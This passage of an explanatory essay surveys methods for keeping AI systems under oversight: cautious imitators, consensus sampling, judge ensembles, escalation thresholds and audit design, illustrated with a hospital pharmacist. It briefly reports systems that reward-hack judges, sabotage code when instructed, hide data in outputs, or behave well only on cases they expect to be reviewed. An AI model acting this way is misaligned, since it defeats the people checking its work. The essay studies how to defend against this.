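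However, the bound is very weak. It is polylogarithmic, so it shrinks only as a power of the logarithm of $1/p$ grows. Reducing the human's chance of disaster from one in $10^{50{,}000}$ to one in $10^{100{,}000}$ makes the bound only about eight times smaller. Even with just two equally plausible models, two actions, 100 decisions and α = 0.005, the theorem guarantees a risk below 1% only if the human's own risk is below about one in $10^{42{,}800}$. The bound is this weak because the ratios for single decisions multiply over a run, and the limit on asking holds only on average. A very unlikely disaster could coincide with a run in which the imitator asks far more than usual, so the bound must cover a much larger combined ratio.

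The theorems also rest on three assumptions:

- **The true model is on the list.** This is realizability again. If every kept model makes the same mistake, the imitator makes it too, without asking. Cohen and colleagues think it plausible that a close approximation to the human would be enough, but they don't prove it.
- **Developers choose α well.** It should be a few orders of magnitude below $w$, which they have to estimate. If α is too large, the imitator may discard the true model. If it is too small, the limit on asking becomes enormous.
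- **Nothing depends on who made the earlier decisions.** A doctor who submits riskier prescriptions when the model is on duty breaks this assumption. So does a pharmacist who checks less carefully because she trusts the model.

Recording some human decisions before the imitator starts can help in choosing α. Ten decisions that each rule out half of the remaining models would raise the true model's weight about a thousandfold.

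Kosoy's argument about the description length of an honest model supports the opposite conclusion. If the honest model takes 100 more bits to describe than the deceptive agent, the deceptive agent has about $10^{30}$ times its weight. The imitator then keeps the honest model only if α is below about $10^{-30}$. Since $S$ grows with $1/\alpha^3$, the limit on asking exceeds $10^{90}$.

### The fussy clients

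The imitator did far better in a small simulation than these bounds suggest. Cohen and colleagues imagined a travel agent who recommends restaurants to three clients. For each request, she decides whether the restaurant should have plenty of vegetarian options, a Michelin star, unfamiliar local dishes and photogenic food. She says yes to each feature with a probability of 1/3, 2/3 or 1, depending on the client. Each of the 12 combinations of client and feature has three possible probabilities, so there are $3^{12} = 531{,}441$ possible models of her.

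A client quits if the recommendations are more than 100 times as likely under some other set of probabilities as under the right one. So a client who always wants a restaurant with a Michelin star quits after one recommendation without a star.

In 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, the imitator queried the agent an average of about 487 times per run, and no client quit. After 1,000 steps in one run, the agent had a 22% chance of making a particular recommendation to the second client. The kept models' estimates of that chance ranged from 11% to 44%, so the imitator used the lowest, 11%.

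The imitator asked on only 1.5% of steps, but on most steps no client needed anything. Its questions amounted to about 4% of client requests. If all the models start with equal weight, $S$ is about $10^{50}$, so the theorem alone does not rule out its asking at every step. The simulation suggests that the bounds are far too pessimistic for easy problems. It is weak evidence about human overseers, because the true model was on the list by design and the list was short enough for a computer to check.

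### A better reference for a trained agent

The 2024 paper by Cohen and colleagues suggests that this imitator could also restrain an agent trained to earn reward. If the true model is among those kept, any limit on the agent's KL divergence from the cautious imitator also limits its divergence from the human to the same budget.

The proof takes one line. Let $A(a)$ be the agent's probability of action $a$. Since $m(a) \le H(a)$, dividing by $m(a)$ gives a result at least as large as dividing by $H(a)$:

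$$\sum_a A(a)\ln\frac{A(a)}{m(a)} \;\ge\; \sum_a A(a)\ln\frac{A(a)}{H(a)}$$

In the chemical plant, an agent restrained by an ordinary imitator could open the valve every time using 13.8 nats of its budget. If the operator never opens the valve, the cautious imitator gives opening it a probability of zero, and no finite budget lets the agent open it. If she opens it by accident once in a billion decisions, the agent needs at least 20.7 nats to open it every time. Using the operator herself as the reference would give the same protection, so the budget still has to be small.

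The same reasoning applies to new events. The cautious imitator may keep a program that matches the human until something unprecedented happens and then seeks reward. But the true model is still on the list and predicts something else at that point, so the lowest probabilities add up to much less than 1.

Sometimes no agent can stay close to such a reference, because every action has a very low probability. Cohen and colleagues therefore let the agent ask a person instead of acting. They suggest scoring unfinished tasks as zero, so that the agent acts whenever its budget allows.

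The main obstacle to a practical version is that there are far too many possible models to search. Cohen and colleagues thought that using a small group of trained models instead might be progress. But they were reluctant to recommend it where a catastrophe is possible, unless someone could show that the group covered all the relevant possibilities.

### Consensus among a few real models

The closest practical method appears to be consensus sampling, which Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025) describe in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*. It uses several existing models and assumes that some number $s$ of them are safe, without knowing which. It picks a model at random, draws an answer from it, and looks up the probability that each model gives to that answer. It then accepts the answer with probability

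$$\frac{\text{average of the } s \text{ lowest probabilities}}{\text{average of all the probabilities}}$$

If it has accepted nothing after $R$ attempts, it gives no answer, and a developer could send the case to a person.

Suppose there are three models and $s$ is 2. If all three give an answer the same probability, the method always accepts it. If one model gives it 30% and the other two give it 0.03% each, the method accepts it only 0.3% of the time. With $s = 1$, the method uses the lowest probability, as the cautious imitator does.

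Kalai and colleagues prove that the risk of any kind of unsafe output is at most $R$ times the average risk of the $s$ safest models. If those models give an unsafe answer once in a billion times on average, the risk with $R = 10$ attempts is at most one in 100 million. This bound is much stronger than the polylogarithmic one, but it limits risk relative to the safest models, not to a human.

One test of consensus sampling used an image generator. Two sources produced ordinary images, and a third invisibly hid a fictitious credit card number in each image. Choosing a source at random would give a third of users an image with a hidden number. Consensus sampling never returned such an image over 30 prompts. It gave no answer 37% of the time when allowed one attempt, but always returned an image when allowed four. This was an easy test, since both ordinary sources were the same model and so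 agreed perfectly.

Consensus sampling would often refuse to answer, because separately trained language models rarely give the same long answer similar probabilities, even when all of them are harmless. It is better suited to an overseer model that only approves or rejects, because with two possible verdicts the models' probabilities can easily overlap. *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) proposes a variant that tries to identify which models are unsafe for a given task. Consensus sampling can't catch an error that every model shares. Kalai and colleagues note that some prompts can make many different models misbehave, and the models would then agree on the harmful answer.

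### When disagreement is misleading

A common approach is to average the scores of several reward models or AI judges and treat disagreement as a warning. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, show why this can fail. Suppose each of $J$ judges makes an error $c$ that they all share and an independent error $u$ of its own. Then

$$\text{variance of the average's error} = \text{Var}(c) + \frac{\text{Var}(u)}{J}, \qquad \text{expected disagreement} = \frac{J-1}{J}\,\text{Var}(u)$$

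The shared error $c$ doesn't appear in the second formula. With five judges, the more dangerous panel can look far more united:

| Shared variance | Individual variance | Variance of the average's error | Expected disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 1.02 | 0.08 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

A developer who called in a person whenever the judges disagreed would do so mostly for the second panel, even though its average is much more accurate. Better analysis of the scores can't solve this, because if every judge overrates an answer by one point, the scores look exactly as they would if the answer were one point better. Telling the two apart requires outside evidence, such as a person's verdict or an exact test.

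In one of their tests, four judges were equivalent to about 1.5 independent ones. In another, five judges scored 32 answers to each of 120 maths problems. Choosing the answer with the highest average score gave a correct answer for 10% of the problems, although about 37% had at least one correct answer among the 32. Five judges did slightly better than one. Using each answer's lowest score instead of its average, which is the closest equivalent to the cautious imitator, made no clear difference. The model that wrote the answers was very weak, so few of them were correct.

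Disagreement between models may not be a good guide to which cases need a person. Afrin and Shihab cite a 2022 study by Gleave and Irving in which reward models' uncertainty was only weakly related to their errors. Collecting human labels where the models disagreed worked no better than collecting them at random.

A system trained against a group of judges can also find their shared weaknesses over time. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) reports an experiment in which a model's accuracy on maths problems first rose, then fell while the group's reward kept rising. The same collapse had happened with a single judge.

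### Thresholds set with human answers

Another method uses human verdicts to decide how confident a judge must be before it acts alone. In *Trust or Escalate*, Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024) had AI judges choose the better of two answers. They started with a very strict confidence threshold and lowered it step by step, checking the judge's verdicts against human labels on 500 cases. They stopped before a cautious estimate of the disagreement rate exceeded the limit they had set. When a cheap judge's confidence fell below its threshold, the case went to a stronger judge. If the strongest judge was also unsure, the system gave no verdict.

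With summaries of online posts and a target of 90% agreement with the human majority, the system met the target in 90.8% of 1,000 trials. It judged 55.7% of the cases and left the rest to people. GPT-4 never met the target when it judged every case. A threshold based on GPT-4's plain error rate, with no safety margin, let it judge 57.7% of cases but met the target in only 47.5% of trials. The safety margin therefore reduced the share of cases judged by only two percentage points.

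The judges' confidence was a poor guide to whether people would agree with them. On a set of chat answers, GPT-4's stated probabilities differed from its rate of agreement with people by about 22 percentage points on average. Jung and colleagues instead showed it examples of five annotators' past choices, had it answer in the style of each, and averaged the results. This cut the gap to about 10 points. However, examples with random labels cut it to 11, so most of the improvement can't have come from imitating real people.

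This method can catch some errors that all the models share, because it compares their answers with people's. If every judge confidently prefers long summaries and people don't, the disagreement rate rises and so does the threshold. But the guarantee is an average over cases like the 500. A kind of case that comes up once in 1,000 has a 61% chance of not appearing among them, and the permitted 10% of disagreements could include all the dangerous cases. The guarantee can also fail once a system trains against the judge, because the cases then change.

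### Adjusting caution after mistakes

*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) adjusts the threshold while the system runs. An agent proposes several actions, including a safe default such as handing the decision to a person, and gives each a usefulness score $U$. Weaker models then score every action. The penalty $\Delta$ for an action is the total amount by which their scores for it differ from their scores for the default. The system picks the action with the highest $U - \lambda\Delta$, where $\lambda$ sets how cautious it is.

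After each decision, the system observes a loss $\ell$ between 0 and 1 and updates its caution:

$$\lambda_{\text{next}} = \lambda + \eta\,(\ell - \alpha)$$

Here α is the loss rate the developer will accept and η sets the size of the steps. If α is 5% and η is 0.1, a violation raises λ by 0.095 and a safe decision lowers it by 0.005. One violation raises λ as much as 19 safe decisions lower it, which keeps the long-run violation rate near 5%. The average loss can exceed the target at first, but the excess shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of decisions. The guarantee holds even if an adversary chooses the situations.

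In tests with a text adventure game, Claude Sonnet 4.5 played and five copies of the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 scored its options for ethical problems:

| Setting | Steps with avoidable violations | Game reward |
|---|---|---|
| Always the safest option | 0% | 35.0 |
| Target of 5% | 6.2% | 39.5 |
| Target of 10% | 10.9% | 49.0 |
| Target of 15% | 12.7% | 55.5 |
| No oversight | 21.5% | 54.0 |

In a second experiment, a coding agent was sometimes told to sabotage its work. With a target of 5%, the system accepted sabotaged work 5.0% of the time, compared with 55% without oversight. The share of tasks solved fell from 29.0% to 14.3%, barely above the 12.0% for always choosing the default.

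Versions with a single overseer also came fairly close to their targets. The control comes mainly from the observed losses, so poor overseers mostly reduce the amount of useful work done. The method can therefore respond to some errors that the overseers share. But if they all score a harmful action exactly like the default, its penalty is zero and no value of λ can stop it. If nobody notices the harm, λ falls as though the decision had been safe. In the game, separate calls to Claude Sonnet 4.5 counted the violations, so the table omits any violations they missed.

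Overman and Bayati say their method is not well suited to extremely rare catastrophes. In the game, with a target of 5%, λ peaked at 0.82 on average. About 160 safe decisions in a row would return λ to zero, so a system that faced one catastrophic choice in a million decisions would probably have no caution left when that choice came.

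## How could fidelity on the judgments that matter be measured?

Suppose 1% of a hospital's prescriptions are dangerous and its pharmacist refuses exactly those. A model that approves every prescription agrees with her 99% of the time but never stops a dangerous one. Before replacing her with a model, the hospital has to measure how the model handles dangerous prescriptions, and a small random sample contains almost none of them.

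### Kappa, wrong approvals and AUC

Cohen's kappa corrects agreement for chance. If $p_o$ is the observed agreement, and $p_e$ is the agreement two judges would reach if each kept their usual approval rate but ignored the cases, then

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

The pharmacist approves 99% of prescriptions and the model approves 100%, so by chance they would agree on $0.99 \times 1 + 0.01 \times 0 = 99\%$. That is exactly how often they do agree, so

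$$\kappa = \frac{0.99-0.99}{1-0.99} = 0$$

The wrong-approval rate is the share of dangerous cases that a judge approves. For this model, it is 100%. AUC (area under the curve) is the chance that a judge gives a random safe case a higher score than a random dangerous one, with a tie counting as half. The model gives every case the same score, so its AUC is 0.5, the same as random guessing.

The table compares it with two other models on 10,000 prescriptions, of which 100 are dangerous:

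| Model | Agreement | Kappa | Wrong-approval rate | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 99% | 0 | 100% | 0.50 |
| Refuses 50 dangerous prescriptions and 10 safe ones | 99.4% | 0.62 | 50% | 0.75 |
| Refuses 90 dangerous prescriptions and 297 safe ones | 96.9% | 0.36 | 10% | 0.94 |

Kappa reveals the first model's failure, but ranks the second above the third because it counts a wrong refusal as heavily as a wrong approval. AUC ranks the three in the order a patient would choose, but it is still an average. If a model ranks 99 of the 100 dangerous prescriptions below every safe one and gives the last the highest score of all, its AUC is 0.99, and a system that searches for high scores will find that dangerous prescription.

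Kappa also depends on how common each kind of case is. A model that judges 90% of dangerous cases and 90% of safe cases correctly has a kappa of 0.80 if half the cases are dangerous, but only 0.14 if 1% are. *Chain of Risk* (2026) reports kappas of 0.71 and 0.74 between AI judges and people on whether a model's reasoning and answers were unsafe. The 80 examples were balanced between safe and unsafe, so the same judges would probably score lower where unsafe answers are rare. In *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026), human raters agreed 85.2% of the time on whether texts were coherent, but their kappa was only 0.24 because almost all the texts were coherent.

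It is therefore better to report the two kinds of error separately. *Remembering More, Risking More* (2026) gives the counts needed to do this for a judge based on Claude Sonnet 3.5. A person and the judge both checked 855 pairs of answers from an AI agent, one written with access to stored memories and one without:

| Answers | Agreement | Kappa | Unsafe answers approved | Safe answers flagged |
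|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without memories | 95% | 0.78 | 4 of 83 | 35 of 772 |
| With memories | 87% | 0.67 | 2 of 177 | 112 of 678 |

The judge had lower agreement and kappa on the answers written with memories, but it missed a smaller share of the unsafe ones. There were so few misses that this difference could be chance.

Other judges err in the opposite direction. *UDHRBench* (2026) tested how well four judges could tell whether answers respected human rights, and three missed violations more often than they flagged acceptable answers. With one of the prompts, one of those three missed about 20 violations for every acceptable answer it flagged. In *AICompanionBench* (2026), 20 models acting as judges flagged from 3% to 90% of harmless conversations with AI companions, depending on the model.

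A judge can score well overall and still fail completely on the cases that matter. *FLORA* (2026), a project on training data for robots, tested ten general-purpose models as judges of robots' actions. GPT-6 Astra scored highest of the ten on three of the benchmark's four measures, but it scored zero on the fourth, the share of failures recognised. A model the project trained for this task recognised 53% of failures.

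### How closely do judges match people?

People disagree with one another, so perfect agreement is the wrong standard for many tasks. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) proposes comparing the model with the people it would replace. At least three people label the same 50 to 100 cases. The test leaves out one person at a time and counts how often the model matches the remaining people at least as well as that person does. The model wins the comparison if it does no more than 10 percentage points worse than a crowd worker, or 20 points worse than an expert. The test allows this margin because the model is cheaper. A model that wins at least half of the comparisons passes.

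A model's raw accuracy is a poor guide to whether it will pass. GPT-4o matched the majority on only 38% of questions about how two words are related, but it passed because pairs of people agreed on only 33%. On comparisons between chatbots, it matched the majority 68% of the time and pairs of experts agreed 66% of the time, but it failed. Results also varied within tasks. For images of skin lesions, every model tested could replace a person in judging colour, but the models struggled with asymmetry and irregular borders.

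A useless safety judge can pass the basic test. Suppose three pharmacists who always agree check 100 prescriptions, one of which is dangerous. A model that approves everything does worse than each pharmacist on only one case in 100, well within the allowance, so the test counts it as beating all three. Calderon and colleagues offer a modified version for data in which one label is much more common than the others.

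*AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) uses a measure that corrects for chance. It replaces one of three human labels for each case with the model's label and checks whether agreement within the panel falls. By default, it accepts at most a 10% increase in disagreement. The model that approves everything would fail, because its labels would cut the pharmacists' agreement from 1 to about 0.5. The test also works when different people label different cases, which is common in large projects.

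Omar and colleagues tested 18 models on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. Models passed in 35% of the combinations with a standard step-by-step prompt, and in 47% when each used its best prompt. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, passing on 16 of the 20 datasets with at least one prompt. No model passed on a dataset about loneliness with the standard prompt. People's agreement on that dataset was 0.90, and no panel that included a model exceeded 0.61.

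In a dataset on the safety of chatbot conversations, raters' agreement was 0.20, the lowest level at which the researchers recommend using the test. Four models passed when the test pooled everyone's labels, but only one passed for all 13 demographic groups when each group was tested separately. The other three failed among Latinx raters. A hospital could likewise find that a model matches its pharmacists as a group but not the pharmacists who specialize in children's medicine.

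Both tests are too small to provide much evidence about rare dangers. If 1% of cases are dangerous, a random sample of 100 has a 37% chance of containing none. Omar and colleagues also note that their test can't detect errors that the model shares with people.

Benchmarks of reward models usually define the right answer in advance. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tested reward models and AI judges on 1,865 prompts in six areas. For most prompts, the model had to pick the one good answer out of four, so guessing would score 25%. The best model averaged 84.1%. It scored 96.7% on safety, which tested whether it preferred answers that rightly refused or complied, but only 66.3% on following precise instructions. The researchers chose the right safety answers using written rubrics and checked each by hand, so a high safety score shows agreement with their rules, which may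 differ from a particular overseer's.

### The right verdict for the wrong reason

A judge can match people on familiar cases by relying on something they would consider irrelevant. *IsoVRBench* (2026) found that, in benchmarks where people chose the better of two AI-generated video clips, the names of the programs that made the clips were enough to predict 74–78% of the choices. These predictions were more accurate than those of VideoReward, a reward model that watches the clips. A judge that had learned to recognise each program's style could score well without assessing the quality people were asked about, but it would fail when a good program made a bad clip.

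In *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, Russo, Nozza and colleagues (2026) compared models with people on both their moral verdicts and their reasons. They collected 1,618 moral dilemmas from a Reddit forum, such as whether someone should help pay for a brother's graduate school, and 51,776 human replies giving a verdict on whether the behaviour was acceptable and an explanation. They asked models about each dilemma as many times as people had answered it, then compared the share of "acceptable" verdicts.

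Models' verdicts were close to people's when nearly everyone agreed. On the most divisive dilemmas, the share of "acceptable" verdicts from GPT models differed from the human share by about 34 percentage points on average, and even the best models often gave one dominant verdict. An agreement rate doesn't show this difference, because on an evenly split dilemma a model that always answers "acceptable" scores 50%, the same as a model that reproduces the human split exactly.

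The reasons differed more than the verdicts. Nine of the ten values that models mentioned most often were also in the human top ten, but the top ten made up 81.6% of the models' mentions and only 35.2% of people's. Autonomy alone made up 22.3% of the models' mentions and 5.5% of people's. People more often brought up inclusivity, communication and the welfare of children. A judge that leaves out such considerations can still reach the right verdict when they don't affect it, but can go wrong when one of them is decisive.

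The reason a judge writes down may not be what caused its verdict, whether the judge is a model or a person. Changing one fact and seeing what the judge does is more reliable. If a model says it refused a prescription because of the patient's kidney disease, the hospital can remove the disease from the record and see whether the model still refuses.

### The cost of testing for rare failures

If a model makes a wrong approval with probability $p$ on each case, the chance that $n$ random tests reveal none is

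$$(1-p)^n \approx e^{-pn}$$

If the rate of wrong approvals is $p$, the chance of seeing none in $n$ tests falls to 5% when $pn = \ln 20 \approx 3$. So if $n$ tests produce no wrong approvals, we can be 95% confident that the rate is below about $3/n$. If there is one wrong approval, the bound rises to about $4.7/n$.

The table assumes that a reviewer works 2,000 hours a year:

| Rate to rule out | Tests needed, with no errors | Work at one minute per case | Work at one hour per case |
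|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 5 hours | 2 months |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 3 months | 15 years |
| 1 in a million | 3 million | 25 years | 1,500 years |

Christiano's counterfactual loop would take about 820 years to collect three million judgments at ten reviews a day. A perfect score on the 450 safety prompts in RewardBench 2 would only show that the error rate on prompts of that kind is below about one in 150.

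The pharmacist also makes mistakes. If she makes one in every 1,000 cases, three million tests will produce about 3,000 disagreements even if the model never errs. Someone has to re-examine each disagreement to find out whether the pharmacist or the model was wrong.

One obvious way to save labour is to have another AI judge do the checking. A developer can run it on a large number of cases, have people check a small random sample, and use the average difference to correct the AI's results. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, prove that this can stretch the human labels by a factor of at most

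$$\frac{1}{1-\rho^2}$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between the AI's verdicts and the human ones. If the judge is right no more often than the system it evaluates, $\rho^2$ can't exceed one half, so the judge can at best double the value of each human label. Even then, the hospital would need 1.5 million human judgments instead of three million.

High agreement doesn't guarantee any saving. A judge that refused 1% of prescriptions at random would agree with the pharmacist 98% of the time and report the right overall refusal rate, but it would save nothing because its verdicts would be unrelated to hers. High agreement doesn't guarantee small bias either. Dorner and colleagues show that a judge that agrees with people 95% of the time can still misstate a system's success rate by five percentage points in either direction, so it can't reliably rank two systems less than ten points apart.

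In experiments on general knowledge questions and chatbot comparisons, the possible gain was usually less than a factor of two, and often much less. It was larger when leading models judged a much weaker one. Dorner and colleagues note that the limit also doesn't apply when judging is much easier than doing the task, such as when a program can check an answer.

Other methods need different information. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) builds the judge's two error rates into the estimate and lets them vary between kinds of output. *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* (2026) combines labels from several AI models, with no human labels. It requires the models' errors to be independent after accounting for features such as case difficulty, which is doubtful for models that share so many mistakes.

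### Where to spend human judgments

The hospital can save far more by choosing its test cases well. Suppose that a screening rule flags 1% of prescriptions as risky. The overall rate of wrong approvals is

$$0.01 \times r_{\text{flagged}} + 0.99 \times r_{\text{unflagged}}$$

where each $r$ is the rate within that group. If every dangerous prescription is in the flagged group, the second term is zero. A limit of one in a million overall then requires a rate of at most one in 10,000 among flagged prescriptions, which takes 30,000 tests instead of three million.

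This works only if the screening rule misses almost no dangerous prescriptions. If it misses 1% of them, the missed ones make up one in 10,000 of all prescriptions. A model that approved every missed one would exceed the limit a hundredfold and still pass the test. If an AI does the screening, its misses are also unlikely to be random. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found that models are generally poor at spotting unsafe advice in regulated fields such as finance, and better at recognising explicit harm such as violence.

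Developers can also search for errors directly. *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (2026) describes a benchmark, RM-Bench, that inserts a mistake into a strong answer and rewrites a weaker answer to look more polished. A reward model that gives too much weight to style picks the wrong one. The hospital could do the same by moving the decimal point in a dose and adding a confident, well-written justification. Because the tester made the change, they know which version is dangerous without asking a pharmacist.

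A search like this can prove that a model has a weakness but can't estimate how often the weakness matters in ordinary use. Finding nothing may only mean that the search was too weak. Training on the errors the search finds also makes later results harder to interpret. *IsoVRBench* tests reward models by altering videos in eight ways, such as shuffling the frames. Two models trained on the same eight kinds of alteration scored about 23 points higher than VideoReward. The test videos used new prompts, but the result doesn't show whether the models would detect other kinds of alteration.

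Random audits during use, as in Christiano's counterfactual loop, don't require a perfect screening rule or a clever attacker, and they stay current as the cases change. The hospital can audit risky cases more often without biasing the estimate if it weights each error by one divided by its chance of being audited. Suppose 10,000 out of a million prescriptions are flagged, and the hospital audits 10% of those and 0.1% of the rest, for a total of about 2,000 reviews. Each error found among the flagged prescriptions then counts as 10, and each error found among the others counts as 1,000.

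The estimate is right on average but very uncertain for rare errors. If the model wrongly approves 50 unflagged prescriptions, there is a 95% chance the audit finds none of them. Audits also have to be blind. If reviewers see the model's verdict, they may accept it without checking. If the system in training can tell which cases people will review, it can behave well only on those.

Giving people more time helps with a different problem, the quality of the human verdicts. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), an AI judge and human raters marked answers to legal questions and agreed 88.3% of the time. The judge accepted about 3% of the answers that people considered wrong but rejected 15% of those they considered right. Some of the rejected answers were factually consistent but too vague. A panel with more time could decide whether the judge was too strict or the raters too lenient.

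Such a panel should re-examine a random sample of the agreements as well as the disagreements, because otherwise it will miss the errors that the model and the pharmacist both make. The method assumes that people judge better with more time and information, which is easier to defend for drug doses than for moral dilemmas. If a panel remains split after long discussion, the hospital has no single correct verdict to compare with the model's.

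### What happens when the judge takes control?

None of these tests measures how a judge performs once its verdicts change the system it is judging. Scores on fixed tests have predicted this poorly. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that among the best reward models of the time, those with higher scores on the original RewardBench tended to produce worse systems when used in training.

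RewardBench 2 better predicts how well a reward model picks the best of 16 answers, with a correlation of 0.87 across 113 models. But when Malik and colleagues used 17 reward models for reinforcement learning, its scores were mainly useful for identifying the bad ones. Reward models that scored from about 50% to 68% produced similarly good systems, and some of the highest scorers produced worse ones because they came from a different line of models than the system being trained. The researchers conclude that accuracy is necessary for good training but not sufficient.

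In *Competence, Not Accuracy*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2026) examined whether a quick screening test could predict how an AI judge would behave when put in control of a decision. They used a program that improves an AI agent by repeatedly editing a document of advice. Normally the program keeps an edit only if the agent then gets more questions right, according to an answer key. The researchers wanted to know when an AI judge could make that decision without the key.

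They assume that such a judge works out its own answer and approves the agent's answer if the two match. If the judge solves a fraction $c$ of the questions, each question has $k$ possible answers, and its mistakes are spread evenly over the wrong ones, then

$$\text{AUC} = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + c - \frac{1-c}{k-1}\right)$$

A judge that is right as often as chance, with $c = 1/k$, has an AUC of 0.5. If the judge and the agent tend to make the same mistakes, the AUC is lower than the formula predicts, so the formula gives an upper limit. Claude Sonnet solved 26.7% of five-option research mathematics questions, which limits its AUC to 0.54. The observed AUC was 0.49.

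Chen and colleagues measured AUC while the answer key still controlled the edits, so the judge couldn't influence the cases it saw. They also compared right and wrong answers only within the same question, because a judge can otherwise score well by recognising easy questions, which the agent usually gets right. On factual questions, this correction lowered Sonnet's AUC from 0.86 to 0.74.

A benchmark also overstates how well a judge handles difficult cases if it drops those the judge fails to finish or refuses to assess. On a set of graduate science questions, Sonnet was right 84% of the time when it gave an answer, but only 62.6% if failures to finish counted as wrong. In the human rights tests, a safety filter made one judge refuse to assess many of the worst answers.

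A judge passed the screen if its AUC was clearly above 0.5. The researchers then let judges decide which edits to keep, and compared them with the answer key and with random decisions:

| Task | Who decides | Harmful edits accepted | Good edits rejected | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual questions | Answer key | 0% | 0% | 0.908 |
| Factual questions | Judge that passed | 0% | 44% | 0.825 |
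| Factual questions | Judge that failed | 33% | 33% | 0.842 |
| Factual questions | Random choice | 33% | 50% | 0.875 |
| Mathematics | Answer key | 0% | 0% | 0.363 |
| Mathematics | Judge that failed | 50% | 50% | 0.238 |
| Mathematics | Random choice | 25% | 25% | 0.350 |

The screen predicted the kind of mistake a judge would make. Both judges that failed it accepted harmful edits, while the judge that passed accepted none. The screen did not predict the final score, since the judge that passed did no better than random choice. These results are only suggestive, because there were just three runs on factual questions and two on mathematics. With so few runs, the true error rate could still be substantial even where the observed rate was zero. Each question in both tasks also had a single right answer, unlike many of an overseer's decisions.

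The length of a test can also change which judge looks better. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) trained language models against AI judges and rated the results with a separate evaluator. The rating of a model trained against one specially trained judge peaked at 803 and then fell to 501. By then, a model trained against an ordinary version of the judge was rated 542. Stopping at the peak would have made the specially trained judge look much better than the ordinary one instead of slightly worse.

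### A combined protocol

The following protocol synthesizes the cited work, but none of the studies tested it as a whole. It uses the hospital's model as an example.

1. Test the model offline. Several pharmacists judge the same prescriptions without seeing the model's verdicts. One set is a random sample of ordinary prescriptions, and another contains a few thousand dangerous ones of every known kind. A panel with more time settles disagreements and rechecks some of the agreements. The hospital reports wrong approvals and wrong refusals separately for each kind of danger, compares them with the pharmacists' own error rates, and counts unfinished answers as failures. If the model approves none of 3,000 dangerous prescriptions, its wrong-approval rate on prescriptions like those is probably below 0.1%.

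2. Attack the model. People and AI systems get a fixed amount of time to find dangerous prescriptions that it approves. They change one detail at a time, so that they know the right verdict and can see whether the model responds to the detail that matters. The hospital keeps some kinds of attack out of the model's training and uses them only for testing. It records how much effort each success took, because a model that fails after ten attempts is much weaker than one that fails after 100,000.

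3. Put the model under optimization pressure. In a simulation, another system learns to write prescriptions that the model approves, and it trains for longer than any real user is likely to try. Pharmacists blindly check samples from several stages of training, including the stages after quality appears to peak. The hospital runs the same experiment with random verdicts and, on a smaller scale, with real pharmacists. If dangerous approvals become more common as training continues, the model isn't fit to serve as a training target, even if it did well in the first two tests.

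A model that passes the first test but fails the third could still be useful for checking separate cases that nobody has optimised against it. Even then, the hospital would need random audits once the model was in use, because doctors learn which wording gets a prescription approved and new drugs create dangers that were not in any test set.
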